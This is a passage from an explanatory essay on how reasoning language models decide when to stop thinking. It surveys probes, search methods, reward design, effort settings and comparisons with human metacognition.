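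Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the 8-billion-parameter model early on MATH. They cut each trace at the first answer whose score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and scored 88.2%, against 88.6% for full traces. At 0.9 it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5%, against 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. On these problems, roughly the last fifth of the reasoning contributed almost nothing, and the activations contained enough information for the probe to remove it. This is the best direct support for the second view, though it comes from one small model on one kind of problem.

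The probes transferred unevenly to other material. The results for the same model show the AUC first, with the average calibration error in brackets. GSM8K contains elementary-school word problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
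| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probe trained on elementary-school math was barely better than guessing on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them, so the signal was weak to begin with. The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but their probabilities were off by 25 to 28 points on AIME. Such errors affect stopping because the threshold depends on the probability as well as the ranking.

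Other models gave a different pattern. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the logic probe reached 0.89 on MATH. With QwQ-32B, the MATH probe fell to 0.55 on GSM8K, which is also mathematics but much easier. The subject alone therefore did not predict where a probe would work.

### Finding shorter traces by search

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the same information in the probabilities a model assigns to its own text, which requires no answer key. They started from the observation that when a model attempts the same problem repeatedly, its shorter attempts are often better. In an experiment they cite, taking QwQ-32B's shortest response instead of a random one raised accuracy by two points and used 31% fewer tokens. The model could evidently write good short traces but usually wrote longer ones.

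Huang and colleagues blame the way a model normally generates text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. The reasoning ends only when the software draws the closing marker. Suppose a model has just finished a sound argument, and the marker has a 20% chance while "Wait" has 50%. The reasoning will continue four times out of five, perhaps for hundreds of tokens before another good place to stop.

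Huang and colleagues therefore scored the trace as a whole, by its average log-probability:

$$\Phi(y_{\le k})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* with a subscript is a token of the trace, and π is the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the marker contributes the logarithm of 0.2, or about −1.6. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, this lowers the average by less than 0.002, so an improbable ending barely lowers the average of an otherwise probable trace.

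The search keeps, say, four unfinished traces at a time. It extends each one with its eight most probable next tokens, scores the resulting 32 candidates, and keeps the best four. When a candidate ends in the closing marker, the search accepts it as finished and the model writes its answer.

On 100 MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84% with ordinary sampling and averaged 3,419 tokens. With the search, it scored 92% and averaged 2,609. When the researchers ranked candidates only by the probability of the newest token, responses shrank to 2,129 tokens but accuracy fell to 79%, because the reasoning often stopped too soon. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by accepting the marker only when it ranked in the top half of the eight tokens. This condition made almost no difference to the search that scored whole traces, because the marker already ranked high when it appeared.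 Huang and colleagues conclude that models implicitly know when to stop, and that ordinary sampling obscures this.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The search favours short traces because it stops the first time the marker appears among the eight most likely tokens. Beam search, a standard method, also prefers probable traces but can rank an unfinished trace above a finished one. It saved no tokens, averaging 4,655 on Qwen3-8B compared with 4,526 for ordinary sampling and 2,946 for the new search. The accuracy gain is also uncertain, because part of it may have come from finishing within the limit of about 10,000 tokens used in these runs. With ordinary sampling and a limit of about 33,000, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% on the full set of 500 problems. The search also compares several possible continuations, which a model writing a single trace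 cannot do.

### Training on the shorter traces

Searching token by token is slow, so Huang and colleagues built a faster version, SAGE, which searches over whole reasoning steps. It samples several next steps for each current trace, keeps the traces with the best average scores, and stops when a step ends in the closing marker. It matched the original search, with 92% accuracy and 2,655 tokens.

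Huang and colleagues then used SAGE in training. The model made eight attempts at each problem, two with SAGE and six with ordinary sampling, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward depended only on correctness, not length. The SAGE attempts tended to be both shorter and more often right, so training made the model more likely to produce attempts like them. After training, the model used ordinary sampling with no search.

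The largest model they trained was Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. The table compares it with the same model after GSPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and after GSPO with SAGE:

| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| GSPO | 94.6% | 4,342 | 66.2% | 14,082 |
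| GSPO with SAGE | 94.4% | 2,753 | 66.0% | 9,183 |

Responses became about half as long on both tests. Accuracy held on MATH-500 and fell by 1.3 points on AIME 2025. Ordinary training accounts for almost half of the reduction in length on AIME. Training limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, so unfinished attempts presumably received no reward, which would favour shorter responses with or without SAGE. Smaller models' responses became both shorter and more accurate. One model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 20.9% to 27.1% on AIME 2025 while its responses shrank from 11,669 tokens to 7,167.

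Two SAGE attempts in each group of eight were enough to produce the extra savings, which fits the idea that the model already had the ability to reason briefly. But these results cannot show whether training uncovered an existing ability or built a new one. SAGE training also changed the model's output more than ordinary training did. Huang and colleagues read this as the larger change needed to release a hidden ability, but learning a new habit would produce a similar change.

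### The "termination circuit"

In an informal analysis posted online in 2026, one researcher investigated what makes a model generate the closing marker, mainly using Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on GSM8K problems. The researcher first cut each trace at various points, added a cue such as "The final answer is", and recorded the model's answer. The answer typically became correct somewhere between 30% of the way and halfway through the trace and stayed correct at later cuts, although the model had kept reasoning past that point in the full trace.

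The researcher then broke down the score the model gave the closing marker when it stopped. One layer, the 27th of 28, supplied about 40% of the score, and eight components supplied 71%. The score stayed low as the reasoning progressed, even after the answer had settled, and jumped when the model wrote its final answer as a sentence.

To test what these components respond to, the researcher inserted sentences into the middle of traces and checked whether the closing marker became the most probable next token:

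| Inserted sentence | Traces that stopped |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before the answer had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| A sentence with no answer in it | 0% |

So the model stopped when it had just stated an answer that matched what it had worked out. With the four most important components disabled, the model still wrote coherent text but could not stop. Copying the activations from the real stopping point to an earlier point made it stop at that earlier point in about 99% of cases. The researcher named these components the termination circuit, and found similar ones in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

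This changes the second view, because the model does act on some of its information when it checks a stated answer against its own working. But it does not check whether it has reasoned enough, so nothing prompts it to stop between when its answer settles and when it happens to write that answer down. The researcher suggests getting models to state a candidate answer earlier.

The researcher changed the model's text and activations and observed the result, which gives better evidence about causes than a probe can, but the interpretation is less certain. When a cue produces the right answer early in a trace, the model may have computed the answer in response to the cue rather than settled on it beforehand. It is also doubtful that the circuit compares the new sentence with an "internal" answer, because by that stage the trace may already contain the answer, or sums that lead directly to it,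 and the circuit could be matching the sentence against visible text.

The account is also hard to reconcile with the behavior of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached more than six intermediate answers per MATH problem on average, most of them correct, yet it kept going after stating them. Perhaps the circuit responds only to a sentence that presents an answer as final, or perhaps those models stop for other reasons. Until other researchers repeat the work on larger models and harder problems, the circuit is a plausible explanation of how a few small models stop on school mathematics.

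### Answer thrashing

A rarer failure, seen in much stronger models, shows the gap between monitoring and control more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model works out one answer but keeps writing another. In the published example, the model was finding the area of a triangle and repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48. It noted the mistake in the trace ("I keep writing 48 by accident") and tried again, but its final response derived 24 correctly and then gave the answer as 48.

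Anthropic traced this to the training data, where the problem had the wrong label, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The model's activations supported this explanation. An internal feature that promoted "48" was already active while the model was reading the question, before any calculation. The model then gave the memorised answer over the one its reasoning supported. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use of the model.

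The company revised the explanation two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred on things like variable names in code, where no answer label was involved, so Anthropic now attributes it more broadly to memorised sequences. It estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. The model usually recovers and gives the right output, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty one.

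Thrashing shows that a model can detect an error, describe it accurately and still fail to correct it. But thrashing is too rare to explain ordinary overthinking, and it has a different cause. A model that rechecks 2 plus 3 thirteen times has no memorised wrong answer to override. In thrashing, the model fails to control which word comes next, and a model could control that and still be poor at deciding when to stop.

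### Is the signal good enough to act on?

The best objection to the second view is that a model may be right not to act on a signal like this. A correctness probe estimates the chance that the current answer is right, but the value of further reasoning depends on how much it would raise that chance. An answer that is 90% likely to be right may still merit a quick check. If an answer is only 10% likely to be right but more reasoning won't help, the model should stop, even though a rule based on the probe would make it continue. A model can also abandon a right answer as it reasons, which makes the gain from another step even harder to estimate.

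The other difficulty is that a stopping threshold is safe only where the probe is well calibrated, and the MATH-trained probe was not well calibrated on AIME. If its scores there were too high, as one might expect when a probe moves from easier problems to harder ones, stopping at 0.9 would produce many wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues could find a good threshold for MATH because they had MATH problems with known answers. A model in general use handles legal questions, travel plans and incompletely described software bugs, mostly without known answers, and extra checking is reasonable when it cannot determine how reliable its own signal is.

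This objection does not explain away the results on MATH, where the model had a reliable signal but did not act on it, and used about a fifth of its tokens for no gain in accuracy. But it does limit how far those results generalise. To show that control is the main problem, one would need a signal in current models that predicts the benefit of further thought, holds up across subjects, and has little effect on when they stop thinking. Zhang and colleagues' probes do not predict that benefit, and SAGE finds good stopping points only by comparing several traces.

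## The view that training rewards answers and not good stopping

When Huang and colleagues added a few short attempts found by SAGE to a model's training, its responses became about half as long with little loss of accuracy. One explanation is that the model had been writing long traces because little in its earlier training discouraged them. On this incentive view, models manage their thinking in the ways they were rewarded for, and developers have mostly rewarded correct answers. This view is more hopeful than Herd's because, if training never reinforced stopping well, developers can produce it by changing what they reward.

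### What a reward for correct answers teaches

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the usual scheme for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A symbolic calculator can grade mathematics, and a set of tests can grade code. The reasoning trace does not affect the grade. DeepSeek tried to use the trace when it trained R1 but found that this did not help.

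Training reinforces the higher-scoring attempts and usually gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If one of these attempts solves a problem in 300 tokens and then checks the answer five times, training reinforces the checks as strongly as the solution.

An invented example shows what this does to stopping. Suppose the chance of a right answer after *t* tokens of reasoning is

$$p(t)=0.9\,(1-e^{-t/1000})$$

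which rises quickly and then levels off just below 90%. The table gives the average reward when tokens are free, and when every 1,000 tokens cost a tenth of a right answer:

| Tokens before stopping | Reward, free tokens | Reward, tokens at a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

With free tokens the reward never falls, so stopping early never pays. The last thousand tokens add only one point in a hundred, but they cost nothing. With a cost *c* per token, the average reward is *p*(*t*) − *ct*, and it is highest where the next token adds exactly as much as it costs:

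$$p'(t^*)=c \quad\Rightarrow\quad t^*=1000\,\ln\frac{0.9}{1000\,c}$$

For *c* = 0.0001, the model should stop after about 2,200 tokens, when its answer has an 80% chance of being right. This is the same value-of-computation rule, except that the developer now chooses *c*.

A single price has a side effect on hard problems. Replace the 1,000 in the formulas with a larger number, so that the same progress takes more tokens, and the best stopping points change as follows:

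| Tokens setting the pace of progress | Best stop at 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | Best stop at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,200 tokens (80% right) | 4,500 tokens (89% right) |
| 4,000 | 3,200 tokens (50% right) | 12,500 tokens (86% right) |
| 10,000 | 0 tokens (0% right) | 22,000 tokens (80% right) |

With the higher penalty on thinking, the model should think longer about the middle problem than the easy one, and not attempt the hardest. A developer who sets the penalty too high therefore trains a model to underthink.

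The incentive view explains wasteful overthinking better than harmful overthinking. If further reasoning changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, longer attempts would receive less reward, so even a reward that ignored length would favour stopping. Training also puts some limit on length, because developers cap the number of tokens in an attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer normally receives no reward. But a cap of several thousand tokens does not favour answering 2 plus 3 in 39 tokens over answering it in 901.

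### Why the same reward favours guessing

Under this scheme, "I don't know" earns 0, exactly like a wrong answer. A model with no idea about a four-option question earns 0.25 on average by guessing, so it should always guess. To make abstention worthwhile, the developer has to subtract something for errors. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and abstaining earns 0, guessing pays only when

$$p-k(1-p)>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

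With *k* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *k* = 3 when it is more than 75% likely.

Training doesn't reward giving up at the right time either. If it doesn't penalize length, a model that abandons a hopeless problem after 500 tokens gets the same 0 as one that fails after 20,000, and the longer attempt might have succeeded by luck. A token penalty makes long failures score worse than short ones, but the best response to a hopeless problem is then a quick guess, which still scores better than honestly admitting defeat.

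This argument applies only to training that grades answers as right or wrong. For tasks that a program cannot easily check, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using a model to grade responses against written criteria. Those criteria could include credit for admitting ignorance.

### How developers train effort settings

Several developers have already put a price on tokens, and they let users adjust it through an effort setting. The methods differ:

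| Model | Settings | How the developer produced them |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Low, medium, high | Unpublished |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Reasoning on or off, with an optional token limit | Fine-tuning on examples with and without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | None, high, max | Reinforcement learning with a different length penalty for each setting |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | Low, high, max | Reinforcement learning under larger or smaller token budgets |
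| Inkling (Thinking Machines, 2026) | A number from 0 to just under 1 | Reinforcement learning with a token cost that depends on the number |

In gpt-oss, a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, sets how much the model reasons. This works only because the model was trained to follow the line. Raschka describes two ways to train this behaviour. Developers can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each label with reasoning traces of suitable length, or they can penalise length more heavily during reinforcement learning when the label says "low". Raschka suspects that OpenAI did both. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides an open recipe for similar settings.

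Qwen3's switch relies on fine-tuning. The examples without reasoning contain an empty reasoning block followed by a short answer, so the model learned to answer directly when the block is already closed. Software outside the model enforces the token limit by inserting an instruction to stop thinking when the trace reaches it. The model then answers from its half-finished trace, an ability that appeared even though Alibaba did not train it for these interruptions.

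DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), then trained a single model to imitate them. The max setting also adds a long instruction that begins "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Raschka points out that the same instruction would not have the same effect in another model, because the behaviour comes from the training.

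For Kimi K3, Moonshot estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple checkable tasks, a right answer within the budget received a reward of 1, a wrong one received 0, and any response over the budget received −1. The company first trained a max-effort version with generous budgets, then lowered the budgets for the other two effort settings. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and combined the nine specialists into one model.

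Moonshot's numbers give a model an unusually strong reason to guess before its budget runs out. Suppose the model is near its budget and has an answer that is 30% likely to be right, while finishing the calculation would certainly give the right answer but might exceed the budget. Submitting now earns 0.3 on average. If the chance of finishing in time is *q*, continuing earns *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so continuing is better only when *q* is above 65%. A model trained this way therefore has to estimate its remaining work, which models did badly in the planning experiments.

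Inkling's training comes closest to using the per-token penalty in the derivation. Its developers stated an effort level in the system prompt and penalized each token more at low effort levels than at high ones. They have not published the exact reward.

Users who don't change these settings get long reasoning. The default is max for Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Reasoning Effort*, and 0.9 for Inkling. Some of what looks like a model's poor judgement about easy questions is therefore the result of the developer's choice of a high default effort.

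### Why more effort does not always do better

Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a guide for Inkling's users, warns that higher effort values "do not guarantee longer responses or higher accuracy on every sample". Even an effort of 0 does not guarantee that the model will skip reasoning. The guide recommends comparing several responses before choosing a level.

None of the other methods can guarantee this either. Training changes how the model tends to respond across thousands of problems, but it doesn't check that a particular question goes better at high effort than at low. On an easy question, the chance of a right answer may already have levelled off, so extra tokens can only introduce an error. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b did better at high effort on the hardest third of a set of reasoning problems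 but not on the easiest third. A longer trace can also hit the limit on total output before it reaches an answer.

The settings may not change the quality of the reasoning at all. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a shorter trace may only mean the model stopped sooner. A model set to "low" could find a more direct argument, or it could write the first third of its usual one and then guess. Both use fewer tokens, but only the direct argument makes better use of each token.

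An effort setting indicates roughly how sparing the model should be with tokens, but the model still has to estimate how much more tokens would improve its answer to a particular question. *E1*, which uses reinforcement learning to train a relative effort setting, reports that the model used more tokens on harder problems at full effort, which suggests some ability to make this estimate.

### Training the judgement itself

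Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the model's attempts, so rewarding short reasoning traces has no effect if the model never produces any. A model that has learned to write long traces rarely writes a short one. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Just-Enough Thinking (JET), which cuts some traces short during training so that the model has to answer from partial reasoning. The shortened traces are still in the model's own style, which makes them easier to learn from than text by another author. JET also rewards brevity, with a quality control intended to keep answers correct.

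JET shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to olympiad mathematics problems by 46.3% and raised its accuracy by 4.6%. The model, a small descendant of DeepSeek-R1, is long out of date, but the result fits the incentive view well, because the model answered more accurately with about half the text once training gave it short attempts to learn from.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained two decisions in the same small model: whether to reason at all, and how long to go on. They first had a reference model attempt each training problem several times, and recorded its success rate and average length. They then trained with the reward

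$$r=V(1+\lambda\delta)-\alpha,\qquad \lambda=\begin{cases}e^{-T\alpha/\tau} & \text{if the model reasons}\\ 1 & \text{if it answers directly}\end{cases}$$

Here *V* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the number of tokens in the attempt, and τ is the reference model's average token count. α is 0.9 times the reference success rate, and δ sets the size of the bonus for brevity.

The bonus shrinks as an attempt gets longer, quickly on easy problems and slowly on hard ones. If the reference model always solved a problem, α is 0.9, and a correct attempt of average length keeps 41% of the bonus, while one twice as long keeps 17%. If the reference model succeeded one time in ten, the same attempts keep 91% and 84%. The penalty per token therefore depends on the problem, which avoids the side effect of a uniform penalty. Shim and colleagues call the accuracy that other methods lose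 on hard problems the "efficiency tax".

Shim and colleagues made the model answer directly in about half of the training attempts, and corrected for this when they updated it. Otherwise, the model might have reasoned on every problem and never learned that direct answers sometimes work. After training, the model chose whether to reason. On MATH-500, it reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems and more than 70% of the hardest. Average length fell from 1,199 tokens to 619 on the easiest problems, with 95.8% accuracy, and by 2,276 tokens on the hardest, with no loss of accuracy.

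The next table shows results on the AIME and on GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of school word problems. Accuracy is the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. DeepScaleR is a similar model that other researchers trained on the same problems without the new reward. AdaptThink is an earlier method that mainly trains a model to decide whether to reason.

| Model, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
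|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% | 716 | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |
| When2Think, always reasoning | 86.8% | 1,652 | 57.3% | 10,046 |

When2Think reasoned on every AIME problem, scoring ten points higher than the untrained model with 28% fewer tokens. DeepScaleR did about as well with even fewer tokens, so the improvement on hard problems does not depend on the special reward. When2Think's advantage over DeepScaleR is on GSM-Plus, where it reached the same accuracy with 23% fewer tokens. The version that always reasons used far more tokens there, so most of that saving seems to come from answering some questions directly.

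The results also varied with model size. At 7 billion parameters, the method shortened responses on MATH-500 but lengthened them on the AIME. Shim and colleagues consider this sensible, since good allocation sometimes means thinking longer.

The reward also does not encourage the model to give up early on a problem it will get wrong. A wrong attempt earns −α regardless of its length, because the bonus for brevity applies only to right answers. This restriction keeps the model from learning to rush through hard problems.

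### More self-checking, but is it informative?

If training rewards only answers, it should strengthen behaviour that changes answers but not behaviour that only describes them accurately. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) provide relevant evidence in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also handle images. For each behaviour they calculated its lift, which is accuracy when the behaviour is present minus accuracy when it is absent.

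Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, depending on the test, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models. They expressed uncertainty in 25–85% of responses, compared with 4–28% for ordinary models. Yet among the text models, responses that expressed uncertainty were 13.9 points less accurate than those that did not, and considering several hypotheses made a difference of only one point in accuracy. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts, at 79.6 points, but it was no more common in reasoning models.

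Harder questions produce both doubt and errors, which could account for the negative figure. To rule this out, Nyandwi and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason and one not, answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. They then compared responses to the same question:

| Behaviour present | Accuracy difference, reasoning version | Accuracy difference, ordinary version |
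|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches reasoning | +31 points | +52 points |
| Self-correction | +27 points | +8 points |
| Several hypotheses | +5 points | +3 points |
| Expressed uncertainty | +1 point | −9 points |

Across attempts at the same question, the reasoning version was about equally accurate whether or not it expressed doubt, so a rule that used its doubts to decide when to keep thinking would do little better than chance. The ordinary version expressed doubt less often, but when it did, its answer was slightly more likely to be wrong.

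Self-correction, by contrast, was associated with a much larger gain in the reasoning version than in the ordinary one, so training seems to have made it more useful as well as more common. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time when GPT-4o found a flaw in their reasoning, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a test of logical reasoning, though, they recovered less often than ordinary models, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

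This is roughly the pattern that the incentive view predicts. Fixing an error can raise the reward from 0 to 1, while an accurate remark about the model's own confidence adds nothing to it. A "wait" that leads nowhere is not penalized when it appears in a successful trace, so training does not discourage it.

The figures for matching confidence are less trustworthy because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled each response. A grader with that information will probably label a confident wrong answer overconfident, which could by itself produce much of the lift. Self-correction and expressed uncertainty are easier to identify from the text alone.

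### Would trained judgement carry over to other tasks?

When2Think's choices on MATH-500 show that even a very small model can learn to match its effort to the difficulty of mathematics problems. This is evidence against a strong version of Herd's view, that training on checkable answers cannot teach this skill. But Herd could accept this narrow success, because a model might learn which kinds of mathematics problem benefit from long reasoning, much as it learns which formulas apply, without learning how to manage its thinking in general. Transfer to unfamiliar work would be better evidence of a general ability, and failure to transfer would support Herd's view.

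The best evidence of transfer comes from a much larger model. Moonshot used a method called Toggle, described by Raschka, that alternates between two phases of training. One phase rewarded correct answers within a budget based on the lengths of the model's own correct attempts, and applied that budget only to problems the model already solved reliably. The other allowed full-length reasoning again, because a model trained only under tight budgets can lose the ability to benefit from longer reasoning. On K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3, Toggle reduced tokens by about 25–30% with little change in scores. The reduction carried over from mathematics and code to GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

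Shorter reasoning therefore carries over, at least to other questions with definite answers. It is harder to say whether judgement about when to stop carries over too, because a model that cut every trace by a quarter would produce the same average saving as one that cut only the useless parts. Stable scores suggest that the model cut mostly useless text, but they don't show that it could tell which questions needed more reasoning. Shim and colleagues leave open-ended reasoning to future work.

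Some researchers doubt that training is the best way to get this judgement. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *DyCon* that training-based methods depend heavily on the amount and quality of training data and are prone to mode collapse, in which a model settles into one behaviour for every input. They left the model unchanged and fitted a simple formula that predicts from its activations how much reasoning remains. When the formula predicted that little remained, the software made words such as "wait" less likely. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model used 16–39% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The result shows that waste can be reduced without a better reward, and it supports the view that models already have useful information that they do not use.

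The newest models in the exam experiment are harder for the incentive view to explain. DeepSeek trained its V4 models with length penalties, yet the models still worked through the questions in printed order and covered only a small share of the longest exams. A defender of the view can answer that the penalties applied to one response at a time. Each token slightly reduced the reward for that response, but the model never lost points on a later question because it had spent too long on an earlier one.

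## The view that the gap is smaller than it looks

The first three views assume that language models manage their thinking badly, and the fourth questions this. Its defenders can accept nearly every measurement described so far and still deny that models think for unreasonable lengths of time, because the usual measures count as wasted some tokens that a sensible reasoner might well have used. They can also point out that people are not good at managing their thinking either.

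### Checks that find nothing

Chen and colleagues counted the tokens after a first correct answer, which requires an answer key that the model doesn't have. Suppose 100 responses each contain a right answer somewhere. By their figures, the first solution would be right in at least 92 of them, and up to eight would reach the right answer only on a later attempt. A model that always stopped after one solution would save tokens on the 92 but get the other eight wrong. If it can't tell which first solutions are right, checking all 100 may be the best it can do, even though 92 of the checks change nothing.

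This way of counting also makes better models look worse. A check counts as useful if it corrects a wrong first answer and as waste if the first answer was already right, so as a model's first answers improve, more of its checks count as waste.

The hindsight argument works only if the model is uncertain, and sometimes it seems not to be. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes using probes to find stretches of a trace where a model has already settled on its final answer but keeps writing. Stopping there saved up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. If accuracy hardly falls, the skipped checks were rarely catching errors, though a defender can reply that settling on an answer is different from knowing it is right, and that people also check answers they don't expect to change. The argument therefore justifies a check or two on an uncertain answer much better than it justifies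 the 12 extra solutions that QwQ wrote for 2 plus 3.

### Cheap tokens and costly errors

Even those 12 solutions cost very little. They took 862 tokens, or about 72 each. Suppose tokens cost ten dollars per million, the first answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each check catches half of the errors that remain. The *n*th check then adds 0.01 × (½)ⁿ to the chance of a right answer, and it pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than

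$$V_n=\frac{\text{price of one check}}{0.01\times(1/2)^n}$$

| Check | Added chance of a right answer | Worth running if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 percentage points | $0.14 |
| 3rd | 0.125 points | $0.57 |
| 6th | 0.016 points | $4.60 |
| 12th | 0.0002 points | about $290 |

So one check is worth paying for on almost any question that matters, and six are reasonable if the answer goes into an invoice. A developer who doesn't know what each answer is worth could sensibly train a model to check more than most users need, since an unnecessary check costs a fraction of a cent and a missed error could cost far more.

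The example favors the model in two ways. It assumes that every check catches half of the remaining errors, but a model that has misread a question will probably misread it again on the next pass. It also ignores the user's waiting time, which is about 17 seconds for 862 tokens at 50 tokens per second. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, that wait costs 14 cents, while the tokens cost less than one cent. In a conversation, delay is usually a better reason to stop early than the price of the tokens.

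Measured gains from extra thinking vary a lot. On *PsychiatryBench*, a set of tests on psychiatric questions, turning on extended reasoning raised the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 81.5% to 83.7% but left Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 77.5%. Newer models have since replaced both. If the extra reasoning cost five cents per question, Claude's gain would justify it whenever a right answer was worth more than about $2.30, which seems a low value for a diagnosis.

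Costs also add up when a model makes many small decisions. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether the way choices are presented, such as a preselected default, sways AI agents. More reasoning made the strongest models harder to sway. But in one setting, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning effort as with minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much with medium effort. At thousands of decisions a day, this could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a month.

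### Tests with no room for improvement

A test that a model already passes can show little or no benefit from thinking. If a model gets 98% of the questions right without reasoning, reasoning can add at most two points, which is less than the five points a single answer is worth on a 20-question test. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, chose the questions in the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench because a model answered them correctly every time, so extra tokens there could only lower the score. That is a fair way to measure waste, but it gives little evidence about whether the same habit of checking helps elsewhere.

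Impossible tasks have the same defect, as a test of coding agents shows. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, asked eight models to rebuild 13 kinds of industrial software from written specifications. All eight got full marks on two of the tasks, so those tasks didn't show any differences between them. The researchers also doubled the number of turns available to one model, GLM-5.3 flash, on two tasks it had failed. Its circuit simulator went from handling none of ten test circuits to passing. Its logic synthesizer, a program that turns a hardware description into a circuit, still produced nothing valid after three hours. To measure the value of more effort, researchers need tasks like the circuit simulator, which a model can complete only with a larger budget.

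The saturation argument explains why more thinking can fail to raise scores on an easy test, but not why scores hold up with less thinking, since a model scoring 98% has plenty of room to do worse.

### When people stop thinking

In their 2017 work on meta-reasoning, the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson extended the study of monitoring and control from memory to reasoning. An answer that comes to mind brings with it a feeling of rightness. When the feeling is strong, people tend to stop, and when it is weak they think again. The trouble is that the feeling depends partly on how easily the answer came, so it can be strong when the answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents and stop there, although the sum that would expose the mistake takes a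 few seconds. (The ball costs five cents.)

People also make the opposite mistake. The 1988 study in which students memorised items until they felt sure also introduced the term "labor-in-vain effect" for extra study time that produces almost no extra recall. Ackerman has found that people accept less certain answers the longer they work on a problem, so they may give an answer they would have rejected at the start.

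The Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to find out whether someone has broken a rule, provides similar evidence. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, human participants did poorly overall. Those who took longer did better than chance when the rules were realistic, but not when they were arbitrary. Perhaps the faster ones stopped too soon, although the slower ones may have been more able or more interested.

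These findings lower the standard that models have to meet, but only a test that gives people and models the same problems can show whether models meet it.

### Problems that take people longer

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues made that comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, with many examples of each. They timed people to the millisecond but measured the models by the number of tokens in their reasoning traces, because a model's processing time depends too much on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

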